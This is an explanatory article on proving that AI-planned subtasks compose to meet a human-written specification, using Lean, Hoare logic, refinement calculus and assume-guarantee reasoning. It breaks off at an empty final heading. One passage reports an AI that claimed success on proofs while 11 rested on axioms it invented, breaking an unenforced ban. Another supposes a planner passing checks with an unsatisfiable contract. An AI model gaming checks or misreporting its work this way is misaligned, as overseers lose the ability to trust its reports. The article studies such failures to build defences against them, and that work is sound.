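# Proving That AI-Proposed Subtasks Together Satisfy a Human-Written Specification

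## What does it mean for subtasks to entail a specification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, a circuit or a plan meets a precisely written requirement. For decades people wrote these proofs largely by hand, and mostly for software in which a mistake would be very expensive. AI systems now write many of them. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) report in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* that an AI proved the correctness of Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used in the messaging app Signal, in 11.4 hours and for $467. The AI started with the top-level requirements and a set of trusted facts. Curve25519-dalek's developers had needed three people and five months for their own proof.

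Suppose people give an AI that writes proofs a task too large for one worker. The AI, called the planner, splits the task into subtasks, assigns them to other programs, AI systems or people, and combines the results. Nobody has to trust the planner, because it must also supply a proof that any results satisfying the subtasks will together satisfy the specification people wrote for the whole task.

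### Specifications and proof checkers

A formal specification states what a result must satisfy, in a language precise enough for a machine to reason with. For example, a specification for sorting a list of records by a key, such as customer records by account number, has two clauses. The first requires the output to be ordered, so that no record comes before one with a smaller key. The second requires the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same records, each as many times as before, in any order. The postcondition in the University of Texas at Austin's *Specifications for a sorting program* has this form, and Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of a course on machine-checked proof, uses the same two clauses for lists of numbers.

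The permutation clause is easy to forget. Without it, a program that ignores the array's contents and overwrites them with the numbers 1 to n counts as a correct sort. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* presents this error to students. The *Case Study* on quicksort, from a tutorial for the proof-oriented language F\*, deliberately includes a subtler error, a specification that lets a program keep only one of several identical elements.

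Even with both clauses, the specification does not fix the method or the order of two records with the same key. A customer who cares about that order has to add another clause.

A formal proof is a piece of data in which each step follows from axioms or earlier steps by the rules of a fixed logic. A proof checker is a small program that goes through the steps and accepts or rejects the whole proof. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant (software for writing and checking such proofs), the checker is called the kernel. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* put its size at a couple of thousand lines. The programs that search for proofs are far larger and may be full of bugs, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody needs to trust them, because they must produce a proof in the kernel's language. Nobody needs to trust a language model that searches for proofs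 either, for the same reason. Checking a proof takes little computation, even though finding it can take an enormous search, and the check does not depend on who found the proof.

This is why people can accept proofs from sources they don't trust, an idea that predates modern AI. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered an operating system that must run a binary from an untrusted source. The operating system publishes a safety policy, the supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it, and the operating system checks the proof before running the code. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula pointed out that the host can do this without cryptography or any outside party.

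Lean's developers have built a tool, *Comparator*, for the same situation. The person who wants a theorem writes its statement in their own file, and the untrusted party submits a proof separately. Comparator checks that the submission proves that exact statement, uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and is accepted by the kernel. It therefore rejects a proof of an easier theorem with the same name. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and a planner's proofs should be treated the same way. Checkers can also have faults, and Lean's developers fixed one in its kernel in July 2026 (Lean, 2026).

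### Splitting the sorting task

For the sorting task, the planner proposes to cut the list in two, sort each half and merge the sorted halves. Each subtask gets a contract, a formal statement of what the worker may assume and must deliver:

- Halve: given any list, return two lists that together hold exactly its records.
- Sort a half: given any list, return an ordered permutation of it.
- Merge: given two lists that are both ordered, return an ordered list that holds exactly the records of the two.

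Suppose every worker meets its contract. Then the sorted halves are ordered, so the assumption in the merge contract holds, and the merged list is ordered. The merged list is also a permutation of the two sorted halves together. Those are permutations of the unsorted halves, which together are a permutation of the original list. A permutation of a permutation is a permutation, so the merged list is a permutation of the original list, and both clauses of the specification hold.

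This argument is a composition proof. It doesn't depend on how each subtask is carried out, so it holds equally well if a person sorts one half by hand and an AI sorts the other. Subtasks entail a specification when meeting all their contracts guarantees that the specification is met.

### What has to hold, and what a machine can check

$S$ denotes the top-level specification, $C_1, \dots, C_n$ the subtask contracts, and $f$ the way the plan combines the subtask results. Three things must hold before anyone relies on the outcome.

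1. The composition proof: for all possible results $r_1, \dots, r_n$, if $C_1(r_1), \dots, C_n(r_n)$ all hold, then $S(f(r_1, \dots, r_n))$ holds.
2. The subtask proofs: $C_i(r_i)$ holds for each result that a worker in fact delivered.
3. The judgement of adequacy: $S$ captures what people want.

A machine can check the composition proof before any subtask has begun, because the statement being proved covers all possible results rather than particular ones. It can check the subtask proofs once the work is done, if the results can be described in a formal logic. This is possible for a sorting program but mostly not for an essay.

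No machine can check adequacy, because what people want is not a formal object that it could compare with $S$. The Princeton chapter tells students that "you can't prove that you have the right specification". In an example from the lecture notes on Lean, someone wants to state that every prime above 2 is odd, but instead writes that every prime equal to 4 is odd. Lean still accepts the theorem, which is vacuously true because no prime equals 4.

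People can still gather evidence about whether a specification is right. The Princeton chapter defines "sorted" twice, once by comparing neighbouring elements and once by comparing any two positions, and includes an exercise to prove the definitions equivalent. A mistake would go unnoticed only if it occurred in both. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, had AI agents write tiny tests for 52 textbook algorithms that AI had earlier specified and verified. For insertion sort, the test proves from the specification alone that the input 3, 1, 2 must produce 1, 2, 3. The tests exposed gaps in 8 of the 52 specifications. One, for a hash table, allowed the insert operation to report failure every time, even when the table had space. Swamy and Lahiri warn that small tests can miss gaps, so the other 44 specifications may also have them.

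*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, while a human reviews only the specifications. The software then locks the specifications so that the agents implementing them can't change them. This protects a specification from the AI but, as Philipp concedes, does not ensure that it is correct.

### The same plan in Lean

Lean allows a planner to write down the whole plan, and to have the derivation checked, while every subtask is still undone:

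```lean
structure Record where
  key  : Nat
  data : String

-- the top-level specification
def Ordered (l : List Record) : Prop :=
  l.Pairwise (fun x y => x.key ≤ y.key)

def Spec (input output : List Record) : Prop :=
  Ordered output ∧ output.Perm input

-- three programs that nobody has written yet
def halve    (l : List Record) : List Record × List Record := sorry
def sortHalf (l : List Record) : List Record := sorry
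def mergeTwo (a b : List Record) : List Record := sorry

-- their contracts, still unproved
theorem halve_ok (l : List Record) :
    ((halve l).1 ++ (halve l).2).Perm l := sorry

theorem sortHalf_ok (l : List Record) :
    Ordered (sortHalf l) ∧ (sortHalf l).Perm l := sorry

theorem mergeTwo_ok (a b : List Record)
    (ha : Ordered a) (hb : Ordered b) :
    Ordered (mergeTwo a b) ∧ (mergeTwo a b).Perm (a ++ b) := sorry

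-- the composition proof, complete
theorem plan_ok (l : List Record) :
    Spec l (mergeTwo (sortHalf (halve l).1) (sortHalf (halve l).2)) := by
  have ha := sortHalf_ok (halve l).1
  have hb := sortHalf_ok (halve l).2
  have hm := mergeTwo_ok _ _ ha.1 hb.1
  exact ⟨hm.1, hm.2.trans ((ha.2.append hb.2).trans (halve_ok l))⟩
```

`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing program or proof. Mathlib's *Control flow*, a page in the manual of Lean's main mathematical library, describes it as a way to stub out parts of a proof while keeping the skeleton correct. Here it replaces the bodies of the three programs and the proofs of the three lemmas. The proof of `plan_ok` contains no `sorry` of its own. The lines `ha` and `hb` record that each sorted half is an ordered permutation of its input, `hm` uses the ordering to satisfy the assumption in the merge contract, and the last line chains the permutations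 back to the original list `l`. The symbol `++` joins two lists.

Workers can meet these contracts. Lean's standard library has proofs of close counterparts in *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas*. They show that merging two lists gives a permutation of the two joined together, and that the result is sorted if both lists are sorted and the comparison is transitive and total, as comparison of numeric keys is.

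A sketch like this can look more finished than it is. `sorry` relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, and Lean's manual warns that anything can be proved from it. Lean's editor still puts a check mark beside `plan_ok`, because the mark covers that theorem's own proof and ignores gaps in the lemmas it uses. The command `#print axioms plan_ok` reveals the gap by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. `sorryAx` stays on the list until someone has replaced every remaining `sorry` with a proof.

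Such a list can also reveal axioms that an AI has made up. Verus, the verifier for the Rust programming language that Sun and colleagues used, has a placeholder called `admit()`. In an early experiment, they replaced every proof in the cryptographic library with `admit()`, leaving 1,178 gaps for an AI to fill. The AI reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had invented, all but one of which were false for some inputs. The prompt had forbidden new axioms, but no program enforced the ban, so Sun and colleagues added one that does.

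With an untrusted planner, it is cleaner to make the three programs variables and the three contracts hypotheses than to leave `sorry` in the lemmas. The theorem is then that, for any three programs, if they meet these contracts, the plan meets the specification. The proof is the same four lines. `sorryAx` should no longer appear at all, and if it does, the planner has left a gap in the derivation itself. This version also matches the definition of a composition proof exactly, since it covers whatever programs the workers deliver.

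Stating the pieces first and proving them later also works for problems much larger than sorting. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, early attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the state of the project. The effort succeeded after it switched to a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements, from which the agents chose what to prove next.

### Admitting only proved output

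Proofs of this kind matter for AI safety because of a proposal in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) that people write a specification, with AI assistance, and accept an AI's output only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. The proposal applies even to AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands, since a proof's validity does not depend on its author's goals. Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. That claim is much more contestable, but the value of checking a planner's proofs does not depend on it.

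Other papers give the proposal different forms. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a consumer who sets a policy and an agent that must deliver each action with a certificate of compliance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adds a world model, a description of how the system's surroundings behave, because many safety specifications make no sense without one. A plan to run a power station needs a much larger world model than a sorting task does, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the model.

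If the AI delivers a single program with a single proof, people have one specification to read. But the planner usually splits a large task into subtasks, and the planner, rather than a person, writes the contracts that the workers have to meet. Suppose its merge contract had required only an ordered list, with no mention of which records the list must contain. The empty list is ordered, so a worker could return it every time, with a valid proof that it had met its contract. All the subtask proofs would pass, and the customer would get no records.

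The composition proof prevents this. With the weakened contract, the term `hm.2` in the last line of `plan_ok` would refer to nothing, and the planner could not find another proof because the theorem would be false. Sun and colleagues relied on the same protection when they let their AI write the internal contracts of the cryptographic library. The top-level contracts stayed fixed, and Verus checked each module against the contracts of the modules it used. If an internal contract had been too weak, Verus would have failed to verify some module above it.

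## How is a step-by-step decomposition proved correct?

The sorting plan runs its steps in order: halve the list, sort each half, merge. Proofs about plans like this rest on a theory that Tony Hoare set out in 1969. Its basic statement, now called a Hoare triple, concerns a single step $c$:

$$\{P\}\; c\; \{Q\}$$

If the precondition $P$ holds before $c$ runs, and $c$ finishes, then the postcondition $Q$ holds afterwards. In a subtask contract, $P$ is what the worker may assume and $Q$ is what the worker must deliver.

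Hoare's rule for sequential composition covers two steps done one after the other:

$$\frac{\{P\}\; c_1\; \{Q\} \qquad \{Q\}\; c_2\; \{R\}}{\{P\}\; c_1;\, c_2\; \{R\}}$$

If both triples above the line hold, so does the one below it. The first step must establish the condition that the second step requires. A further rule, the rule of consequence, allows the first step to establish a stronger condition than the second requires.

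### Working backwards from the goal

Hoare's rule does not tell a planner which condition to put in the middle. Edsger Dijkstra found a way to calculate it. For a step $c$ and a goal $R$, the weakest precondition $wp(c, R)$ is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that $c$ finishes and that $R$ then holds. If $c$ adds 1 to $x$ and the goal is $x > 10$, the weakest precondition is $x > 9$. For two steps in sequence,

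$$wp(c_1; c_2,\; R) = wp(c_1,\; wp(c_2, R))$$

so the calculation starts from the goal and moves back through the plan one step at a time. It ends with a condition on the original input. If the top-level specification's own precondition implies that condition, the plan is correct.

Dijkstra's rules apply to finished programs, whereas a planner has only contracts for work that nobody has done yet. The refinement calculus removes this obstacle by treating a contract as a kind of program. Ralph-Johan Back first extended Dijkstra's language in this way in 1978, and Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, collect the version developed at Oxford. Its central device is Carroll Morgan's specification statement:

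$$w : [pre,\; post]$$

The statement stands for any piece of work that starts in a state satisfying $pre$, changes only the variables $w$, and finishes in a state satisfying $post$. When $post$ does not mention the old values of $w$, its weakest precondition is

$$wp(w:[pre, post],\; R) = pre \land \forall w.\,(post \Rightarrow R)$$

The contract's assumption must hold, and every result the contract permits must achieve the goal, because the worker may return any of them.

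$B$ refines $A$, written $A \sqsubseteq B$, when $wp(A, R)$ implies $wp(B, R)$ for every goal $R$. Anyone who can rely on $A$ to reach a goal can therefore rely on $B$ to reach it too. Wherever $A$'s assumption holds, $B$ allows only results that $A$ allows. Morgan proves that a program meets a contract exactly when it refines the corresponding specification statement, so "this worker met the contract" and "this plan achieves the specification" are both claims of refinement.

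A planner can derive a plan by applying laws, each with a condition to prove. These are some of the main ones, in a simple form that leaves out references to old values:

| Law | Refinement | To prove |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the precondition | $w:[pre, post] \sqsubseteq w:[pre', post]$ | $pre \Rightarrow pre'$ |
| Strengthen the postcondition | $w:[pre, post] \sqsubseteq w:[pre, post']$ | $post' \Rightarrow post$ |
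| Split into a sequence | $w:[pre, post] \sqsubseteq w:[pre, mid];\; w:[mid, post]$ | nothing |
| Split into cases | $w:[pre, post] \sqsubseteq$ if $G$ then $w:[pre \land G, post]$ else $w:[pre \land \lnot G, post]$ | nothing |
| Assign a value | $w:[pre, post] \sqsubseteq w := E$ | $pre$ implies $post$ with $E$ put for $w$ |

Under the law for sequences, a split is valid with any middle condition, but a poor choice can make one of the two subtasks very hard or impossible. The laws also allow different plans for the same task. For example, Morgan's textbook *Programming from Specifications* has case studies of both insertion sort and heap sort.

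### Why decompositions can nest

A worker who receives a large subtask may want to split it again. Two properties of refinement make this safe.

Refinement is transitive, so if $A \sqsubseteq B$ and $B \sqsubseteq C$, then $A \sqsubseteq C$. This follows from the definition because implication is transitive. A specification can therefore be refined through any number of increasingly detailed plans, and the last plan still satisfies it.

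Refinement is also monotonic, meaning that replacing a part by a refinement of it refines the whole. Suppose $A \sqsubseteq B$ and some other step $C$ comes afterwards. Then

$$wp(A; C,\, R) = wp(A,\, wp(C, R)) \;\Rightarrow\; wp(B,\, wp(C, R)) = wp(B; C,\, R)$$

because $wp(C, R)$ is just another goal, and $B$ achieves every goal that $A$ achieves. If $C$ comes first, the argument needs one more fact, that a more demanding goal never has a less demanding weakest precondition. Morgan and colleagues state the general theorem for programs built from sequences, conditionals and loops.

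So the planner can give the merge contract to a second planner, which needs to see only that contract to split it further and prove that split correct. Nobody has to revisit the proof for the whole sort.

Monotonicity can fail in richer languages. *Refinement*, by Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, gives the example of private attributes in object-oriented programs. An improved version of a class may not have the same private attributes as the original, so surrounding code that used them can break. The definition above also covers only the results a program guarantees, so a refinement that satisfies it can leak a secret that the original kept.

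### The sorting proof in full

Let $l$ be the input list, $a$ and $b$ its two parts, $c$ and $d$ the sorted parts, and $r$ the result. Write $ord(x)$ for "$x$ is in order", $perm(x, y)$ for "$x$ is a permutation of $y$", and $x \cdot y$ for the two lists joined. The top-level specification is

$$r : [\,true,\; ord(r) \land perm(r, l)\,]$$

The plan has four steps, since each half needs sorting:

| Step | Contract | What must hold before the step |
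|---|---|---|
| Halve | $a,b : [true,\; perm(a \cdot b,\, l)]$ | $true$ |
| Sort the first half | $c : [true,\; ord(c) \land perm(c, a)]$ | $perm(a \cdot b,\, l)$ |
| Sort the second half | $d : [true,\; ord(d) \land perm(d, b)]$ | $ord(c) \land perm(c \cdot b,\, l)$ |
| Merge | $r : [ord(c) \land ord(d),\; ord(r) \land perm(r,\, c \cdot d)]$ | $ord(c) \land ord(d) \land perm(c \cdot d,\, l)$ |

The last column follows from the contracts by calculation, from the bottom row up. The weakest precondition of the merge step is

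$$ord(c) \land ord(d) \land \forall r.\,\big(ord(r) \land perm(r,\, c \cdot d) \;\Rightarrow\; ord(r) \land perm(r, l)\big)$$

$ord(r)$ follows directly from the contract. Every permutation of $c \cdot d$ is a permutation of $l$ exactly when $c \cdot d$ is a permutation of $l$. The formula therefore simplifies to the entry in the bottom row.

That entry becomes the goal for sorting the second half. The contract for $d$ guarantees $ord(d)$, so this requirement is met. Since $d$ is a permutation of $b$, the requirement on $c \cdot d$ becomes the same requirement on $c \cdot b$. In the same way, sorting the first half meets the requirement $ord(c)$ and replaces $c \cdot b$ with $a \cdot b$. The halving contract guarantees the remaining requirement, $perm(a \cdot b, l)$. The condition on the input is $true$, so the plan meets the specification for every list.

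Given the keys 3, 1, 2, a worker might return the halves (3, 1) and (2). The sorted halves are (1, 3) and (2), and the merged list is (1, 2, 3). The halving contract does not require equal lengths, and this proof does not rely on them.

The same calculation shows exactly where the proof breaks if the merge contract loses its permutation clause and a worker may return an empty list. The contract is then $r : [ord(c) \land ord(d),\; ord(r)]$, and its weakest precondition for the same goal is

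$$ord(c) \land ord(d) \land \forall r.\,\big(ord(r) \;\Rightarrow\; ord(r) \land perm(r, l)\big)$$

The empty list is a counterexample for any nonempty $l$, such as (3, 1, 2), and a list with one record is a counterexample when $l$ is empty. The weakest precondition is therefore $false$, so no state before the merge is sufficient, whatever the earlier workers do.

A planner could still make the composition proof succeed by changing the contract for the second half to $d : [true, false]$. The weakest precondition of that contract is $true$ for every goal, because no result satisfies $false$ and so there is nothing left to check. The proof is then valid, but no worker can meet the contract. Morgan calls such contracts miracles and gives a test for them. A contract is feasible if, for every starting state its precondition allows, some result satisfies its postcondition. A planner's contracts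 need this check as well as the composition proof.

### Why "sort by sorting" must fail

The contract for sorting a half is the original specification applied to that half. As in merge sort, a worker can meet it by applying the same plan again until the lists are too short to need sorting.

Without a further condition, however, the planner could propose a one-step plan that sorts $l$ by sorting $l$. The step's contract is identical to the specification, so if the step meets its contract, the whole plan meets the specification. But if the step calls the same plan, the program runs forever. Hoare's original triples would not exclude this program, because they specify only what holds if a program finishes, and a program that never finishes satisfies all of them.

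Cavalcanti and colleagues illustrate the problem with a procedure that only calls itself. Its definition is the equation $X = X$, which every program satisfies. The refinement calculus takes the least refined of these programs as the procedure's meaning. This program, called *abort*, guarantees nothing, not even that it finishes.

The remedy is a measure, a whole number that cannot go below zero and that gets smaller with every recursive call. For sorting, the length of the list will do. The proof may then assume the sorting contract only for lists shorter than $l$:

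$$c : [\,len(a) < len(l),\; ord(c) \land perm(c, a)\,]$$

and similarly for $d$ and $b$. "Sort by sorting" now requires $len(l) < len(l)$, which is false, so the proof fails.

The extra condition also exposes a gap in the halving contract. As it stands, a worker may return the whole list as the first part and an empty list as the second. This did no harm while somebody else did the sorting, but in a recursive plan it is "sort by sorting" again. The repaired plan first splits into cases. If $l$ has at most one record, the plan returns it unchanged. Otherwise it uses a stronger contract for halving:

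$$a,b : [\,len(l) \geq 2,\; perm(a \cdot b,\, l) \land len(a) < len(l) \land len(b) < len(l)\,]$$

A worker can always meet this contract, because any list of two or more records can be split into two non-empty parts. Both parts are then shorter than $l$, both recursive calls satisfy their preconditions, and the rest of the proof holds as before. By induction on length, the plan finishes with a correct result for every list.

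Loops need the same kind of measure. Morgan's law for introducing a loop requires an invariant, which is a condition that each pass preserves, and a variant, which is an integer that each pass decreases without taking it below zero.

### Changing how the data are represented

So far every step has worked on lists of records. If the records are large, a worker may instead leave them in place and sort a list of their positions. For the keys 3, 1, 2 in positions 0, 1, 2, the answer would be 1, 2, 0. That is not an ordered list of records, so it does not appear to meet the contract.

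Data refinement deals with such cases by relating the two representations. Cavalcanti and colleagues use the example of a set stored as a sequence. The abstract operation adds a new element $e$ to a set $s$, and the concrete one appends $e$ to a sequence $t$. The laws for strengthening and weakening conditions cannot compare the two operations, because they act on different variables. An abstraction function connects the variables, in this example by mapping a sequence to the set of its elements. Appending $e$ to the sequence adds $e$ to the corresponding set, so the concrete operation does what the abstract one requires.

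When the representations persist over many operations, the usual proof method is forward simulation. The planner supplies a relation between abstract and concrete states and proves that:

- every concrete starting state is related to some abstract starting state;
- whenever the abstract operation can run in a state, the concrete operation can run in every related state;
- from related states, each possible concrete operation has a matching abstract one that leads to related states again and gives the same output.

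By induction, every run of the concrete system then corresponds to a run that the abstract specification allows. In the sorting example, the function maps a list of positions to the records found there, so the list 1, 2, 0 stands for the records with keys 1, 2, 3. Swapping two positions corresponds to swapping two records. The plan still needs a final step that fetches the records in that order, because otherwise the customer will receive the positions instead of the records.

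### Language models that propose the steps

A checker can apply the laws and test their conditions mechanically, but it cannot mechanically choose a good middle condition, case split or loop invariant. People used to supply these, which made refinement laborious and limited its use. A language model can propose them instead, and a bad proposal only wastes time.

In *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024) built a tool in which GPT-4 chooses a refinement law and fills in its open parts. The tool works out the conditions the law requires and passes them to the proof assistant Coq and to automatic theorem provers. If the proof fails, GPT-4 receives the error and any counterexample and tries again. After repeated failures, the tool goes back a step and GPT-4 chooses another law.

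One of their examples is to find numbers $x$ and $y$ at most $e$ apart that enclose the square root of $N$. When asked for the whole program in one go, GPT-4 searched between 0 and $N$. That is wrong for $N$ below 1, because the square root is then larger than $N$. In the refinement version, the model first split the task in two, with the middle condition

$$x^2 \leq N < y^2$$

It then proposed $x = 0$ and $y = N + 1$ for the first part, and the provers confirmed that these values satisfy the condition. The choice $y = N$ would have failed the check. The second part is a loop that repeatedly halves the interval while preserving the condition.

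Cai and colleagues tested the tool on 157 problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, for which they had formal specifications. Its programs passed the tests for 150 problems. They still passed for all 150 under EvalPlus, which has on average more than 80 times as many tests per problem. The fairest comparison is with GPT-4 working alone from the same specifications and an English description, which fell from 148 to 142. The tool therefore led by two problems on the original tests and by eight on the harder ones.

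The tool does not always prove that loops finish, and Cai and colleagues count a program without such a proof as partially correct. In calculations with decimal fractions, rounding can stop an interval from shrinking, so one of their laws inserts a check that the measure has changed on each pass. The specifications also needed human review because GPT-4 had translated only 115 of the 157 correctly, and the researchers checked all of them by hand.

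Cai, Hou and colleagues (2025) presented a successor system at POPL, a leading programming languages conference. Their paper, *Automated program refinement*, describes a tool that can also learn new refinement laws and add them to the calculus. The paper reports more robust code and less time spent on refinement and verification than with earlier methods. According to the tool's page, *Refine4LLM*, the experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

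*LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, by Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues, tests newer models on a narrower task. The plans came from existing case studies, and the models only had to write the code for the smallest steps. Each of four models made ten attempts at each of 57 contracts, and KeY, a verifier for Java, checked the results. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79% of its attempts verified, and GPT-5.5 did worst, with 67%. An older method that searches systematically for code solved 6 of the 57 contracts.

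Many of the failures had causes other than faulty logic. Of 643 failed attempts, 261 contained no code. Another 87 were correct, but KeY could not prove them because they called a recursive method that had no specification. Rejecting correct code wastes effort but does not weaken the guarantee. For most contracts, either all ten attempts succeeded or all ten failed, so asking the same model again would have helped little.

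In the most recent of these systems, the model also designs the plan. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) applies the method to digital circuits. A circuit may run indefinitely, so a postcondition is not enough. The paper adds a condition that must hold throughout the run and another that describes the circuit's surroundings. Its calculus has 26 core laws. The model answers specific design questions, and software turns each answer into a refinement step only after the verifier Dafny has proved the step's conditions.

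Rejecting a plan can lead to a better one, as in Li and colleagues' scenario of a circuit that computes a greatest common divisor. The circuit holds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must keep their greatest common divisor unchanged until they are equal. The model first requires $a + b$ to fall in every clock cycle, so that the process must end. Dafny finds a counterexample when $a = b$, because no update can then both reduce the sum and preserve the divisor. The software backtracks, and the model splits the step into three cases, $a > b$, $a < b$ and $a = b$. It requires the sum to fall only in the first two, where the circuit subtracts the smaller number from the larger.

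Li and colleagues evaluated the system on three sets of circuit-design problems. They found 210 problems sound and 26 defective, for example because the tests contradicted the written task. On the sound problems, with the tests hidden, the results were:

| Method | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| One request to the model | 198 | 200 |
| MAGE, a system of several agents | 203 | 202 |
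| Stepwise refinement | 202 | 201 |

Refinement gave each design a proof that it meets its formal contract and a record of the decision behind every line, but it did not noticeably increase the number of designs that passed. The scores understate the benefit because tests miss many errors. Li and colleagues cite a finding that 44.2% of AI-generated designs that passed every test in one of these problem sets failed formal verification.

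The proof starts from the contract, though, which in this system a language model translates from the written task. Automatic checks and a second model look for mistakes, and an engineer may review the result, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to confirm that the contract matches what they meant. The wording of the task affected the results on the nine defective problems where the tests contradicted it. No design passed the tests when the system worked from the original text, but six did after the researchers rewrote the task to agree with the tests, each with a proof that it met the altered contract.

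The system can also reuse recurring series of steps, which Li and colleagues packaged into 11 larger laws. These laws are all derived from the core ones, so people don't have to trust anything new. With Gemini 4 Argon, the system solved 224 problems with or without the larger laws, but it needed 2.1 times as many steps and 5.1 times as much solving time without them.

Some of the core laws divide a circuit into processes that run at the same time, and the condition that one process maintains then serves as an assumption for the others. Hoare's rule does not justify this, because it applies to a sequence, where each step relies only on steps that have already finished. Each of two parallel processes may maintain its condition only as long as the other does.

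## How is a decomposition into interacting parts proved correct?

Suppose the planner has the two sorters and the merge worker run at the same time, so that merging begins before the halves are fully sorted. Each sorter sends its records one at a time, smallest first. The merge worker repeatedly compares the next record from each sorter and outputs the smaller one.

A sorter puts a record in a shared slot, and the merge worker copies it and then sends an acknowledgement. If the sorter overwrites the slot before the acknowledgement arrives, the merge worker may copy parts of two records. If the merge worker acknowledges a record before copying it, even a sorter that waits for the acknowledgement will overwrite a record that has not been copied. Each contract therefore needs an assumption about the other worker, and the composition proof must show that these assumptions hold.

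*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses the same subtraction method for greatest common divisors as Li and colleagues' circuit, but divides it between two processes, one that updates $a$ and one that updates $b$. The specification treats each comparison and subtraction as one indivisible step. A more realistic version of the first process copies $b$ in one step and subtracts the copy in a later one. On its own, this version doesn't meet the specification, because $b$ might change between those steps and the process would subtract an outdated value. It does meet the specification if $b$ never changes while $a > b$. The second process satisfies that assumption, since it changes $b$ only when $b > a$. The assumption is much simpler than a full description of the second process.

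### Assumptions that run in one direction

Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving each part correct under assumptions about the others, and then proving those assumptions. Abadi and Lamport trace its history. The earliest rule they know of that lets processes rely on one another is Misra and Chandy's, published in 1981. In 1983, Cliff Jones described specifications made of an assumption and a guarantee, and a year later Amir Pnueli was the first to write them in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually". In an earlier paper, *Composing Specifications* (1993), Abadi and Lamport acknowledge that the reasoning is circular and not always valid, and look for conditions under which it is valid.

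The simplest rule avoids circularity. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, write $\{f\}\,P\,\{g\}$ when every run of process $P$ that satisfies $f$ also satisfies $g$. With $P_1 \parallel P_2$ for two processes running together, the rule is

$$\frac{\{f\}\; P_1\; \{h\} \qquad \{h\}\; P_2\; \{g\}}{\{f\}\; P_1 \parallel P_2\; \{g\}}$$

The rule looks like Hoare's rule for sequences, but $f$, $h$ and $g$ describe whole runs instead of single states. The rule holds because any run of the pair is also a run of each process. If the run satisfies $f$, it satisfies $h$ because of $P_1$, and therefore $g$ because of $P_2$.

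In the sorting example, $h$ could be "each half arrives in order" and $g$ could be "the output is in order". The merge worker relies on the sorters for $h$, and the sorters don't rely on the merge worker's output. With the shared slot, however, each side relies on the other.

### When circular reasoning is sound

Abadi and Lamport test circular reasoning on two simple processes. One controls a variable $c$ and the other a variable $d$, both starting at 0. At every step, the first copies $d$ into $c$ and the second copies $c$ into $d$.

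Take these two contracts first:

- $c$ stays at 0 as long as $d$ has.
- $d$ stays at 0 as long as $c$ has.

Each contract assumes what the other guarantees, but the conclusion that both variables stay at 0 forever is still correct. If either variable ever changed, there would be a first moment when one did. The other variable would have stayed at 0 until then, so the process that changed its variable would have broken its contract.

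The same argument works as an induction over time. The contract for $c$ requires $c$ to be 0 at moment $n$ if $d$ was 0 at every earlier moment. At moment 0 there are no earlier moments, so both variables must be 0. If both are 0 at every moment before $n$, the contracts require both to be 0 at $n$. In Lean, with `C n` for "$c$ is 0 at moment $n$" and `D n` for the same about $d$:

```lean
theorem both_stay (C D : Nat → Prop)
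    (hc : ∀ n, (∀ k < n, D k) → C n)
    (hd : ∀ n, (∀ k < n, C k) → D n) :
    ∀ n, C n ∧ D n := by
  intro n
  induction n using Nat.strongRecOn with
  | ind n ih =>
    exact ⟨hc n (fun k hk => (ih k hk).2),
           hd n (fun k hk => (ih k hk).1)⟩
```

Nobody has to trust a special rule for circular reasoning here, because the rule is itself a theorem that the kernel checks.

Now take a different pair of contracts:

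- $c$ eventually reaches 1 if $d$ does.
- $d$ eventually reaches 1 if $c$ does.

The two copying processes also meet these contracts, but when they run together, both variables stay at 0 forever. Neither process breaks its contract, because the assumption in each contract never becomes true.

The difference is in how the guarantees can fail. "Always 0" is a safety property, which can become false only by being violated at a particular moment, so there is always a first violation and a part responsible for it. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property. At every moment the variable might still reach 1 later, so a run in which it never does has no moment of failure and no part that failed first.

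A delay of one step matters too. Suppose the contract for $c$ said only that if $d$ is always 0, then $c$ is always 0, and likewise for $d$. Both variables could then change to 1 at the same moment, and each contract would hold because its assumption was false. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. They argue that a worker loses nothing by this, since it could take advantage of the weaker wording only by predicting that its environment was about to violate the assumption. The parts must actually have this delay, though. If two circuits pass their inputs straight to their outputs and feed each other, both can be 1 from the start.

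A proof of progress needs a starting point that doesn't depend on any other part. If the second process set $d$ to 1 by itself and kept it there, the non-circular rule would prove that $c$ reaches 1 as well. The plan that "sorts by sorting" failed because it lacked a similar starting point, and every call waited for another call to do the work. In the streaming sort, the sorters might wait for a request while the merge worker waits for a record. If each sorter has to send its first record without waiting, the exchange can begin, and the number of unsent records then serves as the decreasing measure. The plan needs a proof of progress because a merge worker that never outputs anything still satisfies "the output so far is in order".

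### A rule for the planner

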